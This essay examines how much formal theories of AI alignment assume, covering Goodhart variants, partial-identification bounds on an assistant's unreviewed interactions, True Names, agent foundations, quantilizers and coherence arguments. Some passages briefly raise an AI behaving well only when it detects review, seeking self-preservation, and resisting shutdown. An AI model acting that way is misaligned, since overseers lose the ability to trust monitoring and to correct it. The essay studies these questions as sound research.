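# Weak assumptions and weak conclusions in theories of AI alignment

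## What it means for a theory of AI to assume little

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of it is experimental, but some is formal, consisting of definitions, diagrams and theorems that cover whole classes of AI systems, including ones nobody has built yet. These formal theories differ in how much they assume. An *assumption-light formalism* assumes little about how a future AI is built or trained, or what its motives are, while the results of an *assumption-heavy formalism* hold only for one narrow kind of AI, environment or human overseer. Researchers who favour light theories expect them to stay true as AI methods change. Critics reply that a theory that fits almost any AI is of little use to the people responsible for a particular one.

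*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) assumes very little about AI. It lists four ways in which a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, can stop tracking the real goal. First, picking the highest scorers also selects for luck. Second, extreme scores may occur only in conditions where the usual relationship between score and goal breaks down. Third, intervening to raise the score can cut its link to the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades. Fourth, other people can exploit the measure for their own goals. None of these depends on neural networks or even computers, and Manheim and Garrabrant offer the list to economic regulators and policy designers as well as AI researchers.

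By contrast, AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, assumes a lot. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines AIXI completely, as an agent that maximises expected utility using a universal prior, which gives every computable hypothesis about the environment some starting weight. A theorem about AIXI's behaviour applies to a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot resembles AIXI, and the resemblance may be slight.

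AIXI assumes a great deal about the agent but very little about its environment. Hutter stresses in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI can interact with any computable environment. A claim that a theory "assumes little" therefore needs to specify what the assumptions are about. In the dispute over alignment theory, they are mostly about the AI.

### Weak and strong statements

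Logicians use "weak" and "strong" as exact terms, without praise or blame. Statement A is logically weaker than statement B if B implies A but A does not imply B. In an example from the University of Texas at Austin's *Weak and Strong Assertions*, "this is an animal" is weaker than "this is a cow", so it is true of more things. Adding a claim with "and" makes a statement stronger, while adding one with "or" makes it weaker.

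The weakest possible statements, such as "this number is positive or it is not", are true in every case and so give no information. Such statements are *vacuous*, and theories that assume little always risk being vacuous. The strongest possible statement is a contradiction, which implies every other statement. Theories that assume a lot risk containing one, because two of their assumptions may conflict, and a researcher could then prove anything from them.

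The conclusion of a proof can be as strong as its assumptions or weaker, but never stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, premises entail a conclusion when every logically possible state of affairs that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. A proof of a theorem about AI therefore shows that every possible AI system that satisfies the assumptions also satisfies the conclusion. If other systems satisfy the conclusion too, it is weaker than the assumptions.

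If a theory's assumptions are weak enough that both a safe system and an unsafe system satisfy them, no valid proof from those assumptions alone can show that a system is safe or that it is unsafe. At best, a proof can establish something about the whole class of systems that satisfy the assumptions, such as that most of them are unsafe, which requires a definition of "most".

Mathematicians also speak of a "stronger theorem", which can be confusing because weakening a theorem's assumptions while keeping its conclusion makes the theorem stronger. A theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this conclusion holds", so the version with weaker assumptions implies the original. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment, provided it observes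 that environment fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with a partial view. Extensions like this let a theory assume less without making its conclusion vaguer. A correct proof stays correct, though its assumptions can stop matching the machines people build.

### What a conclusion is worth to a decision

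The more possibilities a statement excludes, the logically stronger it is. The philosopher of science Karl Popper measured a theory's informative content in much the same way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. But someone making a decision cares more about which possibilities a statement excludes than about how many.

Weak assumptions can only yield weak conclusions, but these can still be useful. A conclusion matters to a decision when it rules out cases in which a different choice would have been right. "There is a gas leak somewhere in this building" is far weaker than "the valve in flat 14 is leaking two litres a minute", but it is enough to justify an evacuation. An exact count of a language model's parameters is a very strong statement, yet it would rarely change anyone's mind about releasing the model.

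Critics of assumption-light theories want alignment research to produce guarantees, among other results. A *guarantee* is a proved bound on how badly a system can behave, given stated assumptions. If one of those assumptions is a specific claim about the world, such as that nobody has tampered with the hardware, the result is a *conditional guarantee*, which is only as trustworthy as the evidence for that claim.

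A *design* is a specification that someone could build from. A theory can make strong assumptions without providing one. Hutter defined AIXI with mathematical precision, but he acknowledges in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the model is uncomputable, so it cannot be implemented.

A *decisive prediction* is a forecast definite enough to change a choice between actions and to be shown wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper objected that psychoanalysis made no predictions that could be shown wrong. Freud's theory can explain equally well a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dives in to save it, so it could have predicted neither. Einstein's general relativity, by contrast, predicted a different amount of bending in starlight near the sun than Newton's theory did, and Arthur Eddington's observations during the 1919 eclipse could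 have refuted it.

Theory can offer more than these three products. The essay *How theory can help AI safety*, from the research group Dovetail, makes a case for qualitative results. Programmers avoid an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of its input, even without working out the time in seconds. Dovetail works in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, and expects its own research to produce similarly rough results, with numerical bounds to follow once somebody adds further assumptions. The essay also uses the example of weather forecasting. Chaos theory is extremely general and contains no facts about the atmosphere, so it must be combined with observations of what sort of system the weather is. Together they give a firm reason not to attempt a forecast a month ahead.

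### Bounds from almost no assumptions

The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career studying what can be concluded from assumptions that nearly everyone would accept. His field is *partial identification*, which concerns cases where data and credible assumptions narrow an unknown quantity to a range without fixing its value. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) works through the problem of missing data, and his method applies directly to overseeing an AI.

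Suppose a company runs an AI assistant. Reviewers check 80% of its interactions and judge 4% of those to be bad. Nobody looks at the remaining 20%. Write *u* for the unknown share of bad interactions among the unreviewed ones. Then:

overall bad rate = (0.80 × 0.04) + (0.20 × *u*) = 0.032 + 0.20*u*

With no assumption about the unreviewed interactions, *u* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies between 3.2% and 23.2%. The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20% of the interactions were not reviewed. More traffic will not narrow the range if reviewers still check only 80% of interactions, but checking a larger share would. At 95% coverage, with the same 4% of reviewed cases bad, the range would run from 3.8% to 8.8%.

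The other way to narrow the range is to make an assumption about the unreviewed interactions. If they are at most twice as bad as the reviewed ones, *u* is at most 0.08 and the top of the range falls to 4.8%. Statisticians often assume that data are "missing at random", which here means that unreviewed interactions are exactly as bad as reviewed ones. Under that assumption, the range shrinks to a single number, 4%.

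| Assumption about the unreviewed 20% | Overall bad rate | Against a 25% limit | Against a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% to 23.2% | Within the limit | Unsettled |
| At most twice as bad as reviewed cases | 3.2% to 4.8% | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Exactly as bad as reviewed cases | 4.0% | Within the limit | Within the limit |

A company that would withdraw the assistant only if more than 25% of interactions were bad can decide without any assumption, but a company with a 5% limit needs one, though a much weaker one than missing-at-random. The overall rate stays at or under 5% as long as *u* is no more than 9%, which means that unreviewed interactions are bad at most 2.25 times as often as reviewed ones. A stronger assumption would not change the decision. It seems a good habit to start from the decision and work back to the weakest assumption that would settle it,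 because then people know which assumption to argue about.

The reliability of the 2.25 figure depends on how the unreviewed interactions were selected. If they were chosen at random, they should be much like the rest. If users could opt out of review, the unreviewed interactions might be much worse. If the AI can detect when a reviewer will look, and behaves well only then, the 4% figure provides no information about the unreviewed interactions.

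With the data held fixed, stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, as Manski observed in an earlier paper, so it is always tempting to assume more. But he also holds that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained", a principle he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Part of the law follows from probability, since a statement can never be more probable than something it implies. That reasoning can rank two assumptions only when one implies the other. "Unreviewed cases are at most twice as bad" does not imply "the AI cannot detect review", or the reverse, so logic alone cannot settle which deserves more belief. Manski treats credibility as subjective and says that his law does not prescribe how to assess it.

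He advises starting from the agnostic range and then adding assumptions to see what each one contributes. The usual objection, that the agnostic range is too wide to bother with, is an old one. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who had proposed a related worst-case analysis of incomplete surveys with two colleagues in 1954, later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. The AI assistant suggests that whether a range is too wide depends on the decision being made. A gap of 20 points is far too large for the company with the 5% limit but harmless for the one with the 25% limit.

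A worse problem is that the range stops at 23.2% only because a rate cannot exceed 100%. If we instead estimate the average harm per interaction, and put no ceiling on the harm that one interaction could do, the range has no upper end, even if reviewers miss only one case in a thousand. Manski makes the corresponding point about medical treatments, where analysis without assumptions gives no information about the average if outcomes have no bounds. This matters more for AI risk than for most subjects because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns rare and enormous harms, where such analysis performs worst. A finite figure requires assuming a ceiling, and will depend heavily on the ceiling chosen.

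When the evidence gives only a range, Manski favours the *minimax-regret* rule. Regret is how far the result of a choice falls short of the best possible result, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example of the 5% limit, with no assumption about unreviewed cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.2% to 23.2%. Suppose that how bad a mistake is grows in proportion to the distance between the true rate and the limit. Keeping the assistant could be wrong by up to 18.2 points, and withdrawing it by at most 1.8 points. The rule therefore favours withdrawal, unless a point of needless withdrawal is more than about ten times as bad as a point of excess harm. The company can use the rule without knowing the true rate, but it has to judge how bad each mistake would be.

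### Generality, realism and precision

Biologists have had a version of this argument. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, held that a workable model cannot maximise generality, realism and precision all at once, so modellers must give something up. Some give up generality by measuring one fishery carefully to get testable predictions about it. Others give up realism and write exact, general equations like those physicists use for frictionless systems. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or that it bends a certain way, and his predictions were inequalities, such as one between tropical and temperate species.

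The parallels in AI are loose but helpful. Safety tests on one named model give up generality, AIXI gives up realism, and most formalisms that assume little give up precision, as Levins did.

Levins recognized that even a flexible model, the kind he preferred, contains artificial assumptions, and that these may produce its results. In one of his examples, the standard equation for population growth implies that a species able to multiply faster will have a smaller average population, but adding a single term for deaths from outside predators can reverse this result. He therefore proposed studying the same question with several models that simplify in different ways and trusting what they agree on, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Manski's work applies a similar idea to numerical ranges. Suppose the records of three doctors separately show that the survival rate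 of their patients is between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 50% and 60%. Several weak results can combine into a fairly strong one if a credible assumption links them.

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober disputed the trade-off itself, objecting that Levins had neither defined his three qualities nor given an argument that they conflict, as Hasnes-Beninson (2024) recounts in *A strategy to what end?*. Orzack still rejected the claim in *What, If Anything, Is “The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology?”* (online 2022), arguing that it is logically incoherent, sorts models arbitrarily and gives modellers no useful guidance.

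In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) answered that he had never said the three qualities could not improve together. A poor model can usually improve in all three. A gain in one quality has to require a loss in another only when the model is already close to the best anyone can achieve. Odenbaugh (2002), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, likewise traces the trade-off to the complexity of nature and the limits of the people studying it.

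Orzack and Sober seem right that Levins proved nothing, and his defenders' reading concedes this. This matters for AI because his claim is easily confused with the logical fact that a conclusion cannot be stronger than its assumptions. Levins's claim, that general theories are less useful than specific ones, is at most a tendency, and on his own account it applies only to theories that have little room left to improve. Nobody has shown that alignment theory has so little room.

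In his reply, Levins also distinguishes two kinds of generality. A mathematical generalisation must hold for every member of a class, while a scientific one may hold for most tropical forests, or most of the time. The distinction also applies to theories of AI. A theorem about agents with unlimited computing power covers infinitely many possible machines, but none that exist. A finding about the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most current language models, covers a large share of the machines in use, though only a small fraction of the possible ones. A logically weaker assumption allows more possible cases, but it may not cover more of the real systems that a safety team has to deal with.

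Several results in alignment theory are specific enough to test these ideas on. The power-seeking theorems prove that, for most goals in some defined sense, an agent does better by keeping its options open. The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes a competent agent and a certain kind of environment, but nothing about the agent's training or architecture. Work on inferring goals shows that an observer cannot tell what an agent wants from its behaviour without assuming something about how well the agent pursues it. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures of proxies into categories, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that these do not fully formalise the problem. Causal influence diagrams are graphs of the variables around an AI's decision, which researchers can use to identify what the AI would have an incentive to observe or control.

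## The case for committing to little about future AI

One much-cited argument for theory that assumes little about future AI starts from how proxies fail. John Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, addressed it to newcomers puzzled that some alignment researchers study questions such as what optimisation is, or how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. He begins with a simple plan for aligning an AI, which he calls stupid. In this plan, people label plans and outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones.

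Wentworth sees two ways for this to fail. People sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so training will favour an AI that makes things look good to people. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere, much as humans use condoms although evolution selected them for reproductive fitness. In both cases the AI's behaviour looks fine at first, and may be roughly fine, until a powerful system optimises hard for the flawed target. Then Goodhart's law applies, which says that a proxy stops being a good one once someone optimises for it. Wentworth retells the story of a Soviet nail factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and nails like lumps of steel when they switched to total weight.

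Wentworth concludes that "crappy proxies won't cut it" for aligning powerful AI. But he disagrees with the many people who think every measure is an imperfect proxy that will eventually fail under optimisation, as Goodhart's law predicts. He argues that some concepts have a *True Name*, his term for a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended however hard someone optimises against it.

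### A leak that correlation misses

In his example from security engineering, engineers worry that their equipment leaks information by radio. They use zero correlation as a proxy for zero leakage, designing the equipment so that the leaked signal is uncorrelated with the signals inside. Later, a clever adversary uses more elaborate statistics to recover information about the internal signals.

For example, suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal Y is the square of X.

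| Internal signal X | Leak Y = X² | Probability | X × Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/3 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and it is zero when their covariance is zero. The covariance is the average of XY minus the product of the averages of X and Y, which here is 0 − (0 × 2/3) = 0. The leak gets stronger as X moves away from zero in either direction, so the two halves of the pattern cancel out.

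Yet anyone who picks up the leak learns a lot. If Y is 0, X must be 0, and if Y is 1, X is either −1 or 1. An eavesdropper guessing X without the leak would be right one time in three, and with the leak she would be right two times in three. *Mutual information* captures what correlation misses. It is the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

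H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Since X fixes Y completely, nothing remains, and

I(X;Y) = (1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.528 + 0.390 = 0.918 bits

The total uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, so the leak gives away 58% of it.

If the engineers achieve zero mutual information between the leak and X, no value of the leak changes the odds on X. Processing the leak cannot add information about X, so this holds however ingenious the adversary is and however much computing power it has.

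### Light about the adversary, demanding about the system

Independence (zero mutual information) guarantees zero correlation, but variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Engineers who prove only the weaker condition, zero correlation, must also assume that the adversary will look only for linear relationships. Proving zero mutual information lets them drop that assumption, but it is a much stronger claim about their own equipment. So whether the theory counts as "light" depends on whether we count assumptions about the adversary or claims about the equipment.

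Engineers benefit from assuming less about an adversary and demanding more of their own equipment, because they can take the equipment apart but cannot examine an adversary they have never met. Wentworth hopes for a similar exchange in alignment, where nobody can yet examine a superintelligent AI but people can work on the target they will give it. Using a True Name for that target would require almost no assumptions about how clever the optimiser is, but the definition would have to meet a very demanding standard.

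The radio example still depends on what else the adversary can observe. One reader pointed out that two signals that are useless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a device holds a secret bit, its electricity use is a random bit, and its radio leak is 1 when those two bits differ and 0 when they match. The leak alone has zero mutual information with the secret, but an adversary who also reads the electricity meter can work out the secret every time. To be safe, the engineers need zero mutual information between the secret and everything the adversary can observe, taken together, and that requires a complete list of the channels. The guarantee then holds however skilled the adversary is at exploiting the listed channels, but it doesn't cover a channel the engineers forgot. Another comment on *Why Agent Foundations?* makes the same distinction, giving vibration and magnetic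 coupling as examples of interactions a designer might overlook.

Another complaint is that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. If two independent fair coins both happen to land heads, heads, tails, a naive estimate of their mutual information from those three throws is 0.918 bits, the same as in the example of the squared signal, although the true figure is zero. More throws would lower the estimate but never prove that the true figure is zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems concern generalisation, not approximation. A proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm. Suppose an AI picks the plan with the highest score, and every plan's score is within 3 points of its true value. If the best plan is truly worth 90, it scores at least 87. The chosen plan must score at least as high, so it is truly worth at least 84. In general, if the error is never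 more than ε, the chosen plan is worth at most 2ε less than the best one.

This seems right, and the difficulty is that the proof requires the error to be small for every plan the AI might choose, including plans unlike any that people have scored before. If the scores are accurate for 99.99% of plans and far too high for the rest, a weak search will probably miss the exceptions, while a strong one will tend to find them. The engineers can at least use physics to rule out large leaks under conditions they have not tested, but nobody has a comparable argument about human values.

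Wentworth originally described a True Name as a formulation "sufficiently precise" to withstand optimisation. One of the first readers to comment objected that precision is, on one definition, the opposite of generality, and that True Names seem closer to "anti-precise". Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust". The disagreement arose because "precise" can mean either exactly defined or detailed about particular cases. Mutual information has an exact definition, but it applies to any pair of random quantities, whether they are radio signals or coin throws, and leaves out the details of each case. In Levins's terms, it gives up precision about particular cases to gain generality, without losing rigour.

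Finding a True Name for human values, or for an agent's goals, is a much larger task. Wentworth suggests looking for formulations that turn up in many settings, then testing whether systems that fit the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. In the discussion, he gives the example of a researcher in 1665 trying to define force. The researcher could measure force by how far a spring stretches, but would have no reason to trust that measure elsewhere until experiments showed, in case after case, that force equals mass times acceleration. The concepts of force, mass and acceleration support one another, and Wentworth sees this kind of interdependence as the reason people who set out to define human values soon end up working on optimisation, world models and abstraction.

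Some concepts may have no True Name. One reader asked what the True Name of a crab would be. Another argued that human values are messy, and that any "pointer" to them, a process for working out what they are, would be messy too. Wentworth replied that the value of a nail to the economy is complicated, but competitive markets and reputation keep factories making useful nails, and economists can describe both mechanisms mathematically. He would settle for a similar pointer to human values, which would lead to the right answer without anybody having to write it down. A third reader remained sceptical because a person's preferences are partly inconsistent and easy to manipulate, so working out what an AI should do about them is itself a question of values, and quite possibly a messy one.

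Wentworth concedes that the nail example also shows a process can work long before anyone formalises it. He expects relying on an unformalised process to work less well in alignment, because alignment failures typically look like successes at first, and people who had stumbled on a method would not know which parts of it mattered.

### Theory ahead of the machines

Wentworth's argument explains why someone would want robust definitions, but not why mathematicians could find them before anyone has built the AI. Alex Altair (2025) addresses this problem in *Agent foundations*, where he holds that agency, like computation, does not depend on what the agent is made of. People can carry out a computation with valves, transistors or a pencil, and the same theorems apply in each case. If something similar is true of agents, researchers can develop a theory of agency before they know the hardware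 or the training method. Altair thinks this independence makes the theory possible, whereas critics complain that such theories ignore how companies now build AI.

Altair's main precedent is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability. Turing described an abstract machine and proved that no general procedure can answer certain questions about what such machines will do. The result applies to every electronic computer built since. Altair adds that people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they could build a quantum computer. He even thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries in the nineteenth century could have discovered computability theory without first inventing the transistor, if they had believed the world depended on it.

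Altair accepts that pure thought is not enough. He thinks Archimedes could not have produced Turing's theory, because a thinker needs some experience to point towards the right concepts. Turing had that experience because in 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and he modelled his machine on one. Altair says that today's researchers know agents equally well from decades of living among them. He thinks they lack an understanding of the information they already have, so he sees little use for experiments in his own work. He says that being asked which ones he plans to run "feels like someone asking me why I haven't soldered up a prototype."

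He also describes AI as the reverse of ordinary science. A physicist usually observes a phenomenon and looks for the laws behind it. With AI, people already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms they wrote. They want to know what will follow from those laws. One of his examples is the question of what share of AI systems will undergo instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources or self-preservation.

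Altair wrote in August 2025 that powerful agents did not exist and that existing models did not display the phenomenon he wanted to understand. AI agents have become far more capable since then, and it is now harder to maintain that studying them can't inform a theory of agency. This partly weakens his reason for doing without experiments, but not his argument that a theory could come first.

The comparison with computation has a weakness, which is that agency so far has no set of matching definitions. Altair half acknowledges this when he writes that researchers are "not totally sure which substrate independent thing it is". In the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in ways that looked quite different, but all the definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. That agreement is a large part of why people trust the concept, and it is the kind of evidence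 Wentworth's method is meant to find. An anonymous critic who replied to Altair suspected that computation was a lucky exception, and that most intuitive concepts never get a neat formal theory. Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of ideas that began in philosophical or mathematical thinking, including information theory, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The critic replied that scientists came to trust such ideas only after testing and correcting them by experiment. Both seem right about different stages of the work, since the list shows that thinking can produce a good concept before the decisive experiment, but scientists often sorted good concepts from bad ones afterwards.

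In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair writes that he is not trying to produce provably safe AI. He has the more modest aim of using proofs to understand how systems behave. One of his open problems was how to prove that a process which succeeds across a wide range of worlds must build a model of the world it is in. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, published two years later, partly answers a very similar question. The result is encouraging for Altair's approach because it shows that such a question can have a provable answer, but it leaves open what a safety team should do with that answer.

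### Later problems and longer timelines

Other defenders argue that alignment research must prepare for problems that will arrive later. A mathematician who works on a different part of AI safety has described alignment as coming in waves. The first wave is getting language models not to say objectionable things, and people can partly foresee one or two more. Solving the problems in one wave only gives people the chance to face the next, and nobody knows how many waves there are. Human intuition will probably be of little use after the early ones, as it was when physicists began to study very small scales and had to rely on abstract mathematics. On this view, agent foundations is one of the few guides to the fourth wave and later, and it would be reckless to put every resource into the first three.

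This is an argument for insurance, so it can succeed even if the theory has only a modest chance of being useful. But it does assume something about future AI. The mathematician suggests that as systems improve, they may come close enough to being optimal agents for theorems about ideal agents to apply. If later systems are large collections of loosely connected habits, those theorems could be a poor guide to the fourth wave as well as the first. Another researcher in the discussion preferred a different justification. He wants agent foundations to explain existing agents, including humans, animals, markets and language models, and says theorists have concentrated on ideal agents mainly because nobody has invented the mathematics for the others.

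The waves argument first appeared as a reply to David Manheim's *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety* (2023). Manheim, who had earlier helped define the four Goodhart categories, was responding to a shift in the field. Ten years earlier, AI safety had been almost synonymous with the mathematics of hypothetical agents. By 2023 the field was focused on language models, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of agent foundations, had said that too little time remained for that work to have much effect.

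Manheim thought this premature. He argued that nobody knows how much time remains, and that if there is very little, every approach is less likely to succeed, not only the mathematical ones. Regulation might also provide more time. Methods that control roughly human-level AI may fail against far more capable AI. In an optimistic case, policy and human oversight would work for a decade or two, and researchers would need that time to develop something better. He added that safety work on language models was no longer desperately short of money, and that many people who would be good at the mathematics would not be equally good at machine learning. He accepted that foundational research was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and said it would be foolish to neglect more urgent work for its sake.

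The argument about timelines looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because AI has advanced so quickly. But the same advances have made AI much better at proving theorems, so the mathematics may take less time than people expected then. AI helps most after somebody has chosen the definitions, but Wentworth and Altair both think choosing them is the hard part.

Manheim also claimed that foundational work had already shaped practical research. When asked for examples, he named research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training, and said that theorists had foreseen it through Goodhart's law. A sceptical reader replied that the early work on Goodhart's law was conceptual and not really mathematical. Manheim thought this view of the mathematics was too narrow, but the objection has some merit, since a good verbal explanation of the problem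 might have had the same influence.

His other example, the *quantilizer*, is harder to dismiss because it comes with a proof. A quantilizer is an AI that starts from a baseline, such as the range of things a human might do, and chooses at random from the top-scoring share of it instead of always picking the highest-scoring action. If that share is 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the baseline, so the expected harm can be at most 100 times the baseline's. The proof assumes nothing about how the AI works inside, or about what the harm consists of, except that harm is never negative. It does assume that the AI samples in this way, and the bound is only useful if the baseline is very safe. The result is a conditional guarantee of the kind that critics say the research programme behind it cannot produce.

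### What thermodynamics did for engines

The best historical precedent for a theory that commits to little is probably thermodynamics. In an article for *The Times* of London in November 1919, Albert Einstein distinguished two kinds of physical theory. *Constructive theories* explain complicated phenomena in terms of simpler parts, as the kinetic theory of gases explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules. *Principle theories* start from general facts observed to hold everywhere and derive conditions that every process must satisfy. Thermodynamics, for example, starts from the fact that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Einstein thought that principle theories had more secure foundations, and he placed relativity among them. But he held that when scientists say they understand a phenomenon, they mean they have a constructive theory of it.

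The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 how much a principle theory could achieve. He argued that a heat engine, which produces work by letting heat pass from something hot to something cold, has a maximum efficiency that depends only on the two temperatures. In modern terms:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. For a boiler at 500 kelvin (227°C) and a condenser at 300 kelvin (27°C), the limit is 40%.

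The modern proof requires no knowledge of what is inside the engine. Suppose an inventor has an engine that beats the limit by turning 50% of its heat into work. It takes 100 joules from the boiler, does 50 joules of work and releases 50 joules into the condenser. That work can drive an ideal 40% engine backwards, as a refrigerator, which takes 75 joules out of the condenser and puts 125 joules into the boiler. Over the whole cycle, the condenser loses 25 joules and the boiler gains 25, with no outside work. Heat has flowed from cold to hot unaided, which never happens, so the inventor's engine cannot exist.

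Carnot's limit covers steam engines, petrol engines and engines nobody has thought of. An investor can use it to reject the inventor's proposal without opening the casing. Engineers can also use it to see that a hotter boiler or a colder condenser would raise the maximum efficiency, and that a different working fluid would not. But nobody could build an engine from the limit. When Rudolf Diesel took Carnot's ideal as his starting point in the 1890s, he had to depart from it to get an engine that ran.

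Carnot derived this limit by treating heat as an indestructible fluid that drives an engine by falling from hot to cold, as water drives a mill wheel. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rejected this picture of heat but proved the limit in a new way. Defenders of theories that assume little about AI hope to find alignment results that similarly remain valid when the prevailing account of how AI works turns out to be wrong.

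The comparison is imperfect because Carnot's theorem limits an engine's efficiency, not the risk that its boiler will explode. A similar limit on what AI can do would reduce risk only if it ruled out something dangerous. Carnot's theorem also relates quantities that engineers could measure, whereas Altair's agenda still lists how to measure optimisation as an open problem.

The largest difference is in how well the premises had been tested. By 1824 steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century, and generations of inventors had failed to make a perpetual motion machine. Carnot's starting point was extremely general, but it had been tested repeatedly. Alignment theory has no premise about agents that has been tested as thoroughly. Goodhart's law may come closest, but Wentworth's programme depends on its having exceptions. Altair's other precedents also relied on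 observation. He points out that cosmologists worked out the history of the universe without being able to experiment on it, but they had telescopes. He also points out that nuclear physicists got their first reactions mostly right on the first try, but those who built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, measured its neutrons as they added each layer.

Altair accepts that everyday observation could never have settled the theory of matter, but he believes that ordinary life already supplies enough information about agents. His case depends most on this assumption. People also had a lifetime's experience of heat, but they could not reliably tell it from temperature until they made careful measurements with thermometers in the eighteenth century.

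## The objection that theories which assume little say little

Critics who call general theories of AI empty may mean several things. Some say that a particular claim is true of every possible machine, so it rules nothing out. Others accept that it rules something out, but think it is too weak to support the conclusion people draw from it, or too imprecise to use in building a system. A more recent complaint is that the theorists have continued their work without taking language models into account.

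### Every behaviour maximises something

The clearest example of a vacuous claim comes from *coherence arguments*. Theorists often model an agent as maximising expected utility, meaning it gives every outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability and picks the option with the highest average. Coherence arguments are meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent must act this way, because otherwise it would give up things it values for nothing. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, she pays to swap it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. She has spent three pence and still has just an apple. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have used such arguments to suggest that a superintelligent AI would maximise expected utility, and would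 therefore pursue its goals relentlessly and resist being switched off.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the last step fails, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. The proof takes a few lines. Call the full record of what an agent observes and does a *history*, and let H be the set of histories that the agent's own way of behaving can produce. Then define:

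U(h) = 1 if the history h is in H, and U(h) = 0 if it is not

The agent always produces a history in H, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. For example, a robot that twitches left or right once a second for three seconds has eight possible histories. If it goes left, right, right, we can give that history a utility of 1 and the other seven 0, which makes the robot a perfect maximiser. We could do the same if it had gone left three times. Nothing inside the robot calculates a utility, and learning that it "maximises some utility function" doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

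In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez (2019) reduces Shah's argument to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. He considers the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

The theorem behind most of these arguments does have content. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, one number per outcome summarises all its choices between gambles. With ten outcomes, ten numbers predict every choice among infinitely many gambles. One of the axioms rules out, for example, someone who prefers tea to coffee but would rather have a 50% chance of coffee than a 50% chance of tea, with water as the alternative in both cases.

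But the theorem does not restrict what the ten numbers are. An AI satisfies the axioms whether it gives its highest number to human happiness or to paperclips. Shah suggests imagining a world without chance, where the AI can predict everything. That world has no gambles, so the theorem requires only that the AI's ranking be transitive, meaning that if it puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C. It would be very odd if this requirement implied that AI is dangerous.

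Even transitivity rules out nothing until someone specifies what counts as an outcome. The fruit trader's preferences are circular only if an apple is the same outcome however she got it. If "an apple, after three trades" and "an apple, kept" are different outcomes, her preferences are not circular, and she just likes trading enough to pay for it.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the results that AI safety writers cite in coherence arguments. He found that none of them shows that an agent which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy, which is the claim the arguments need. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments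 do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

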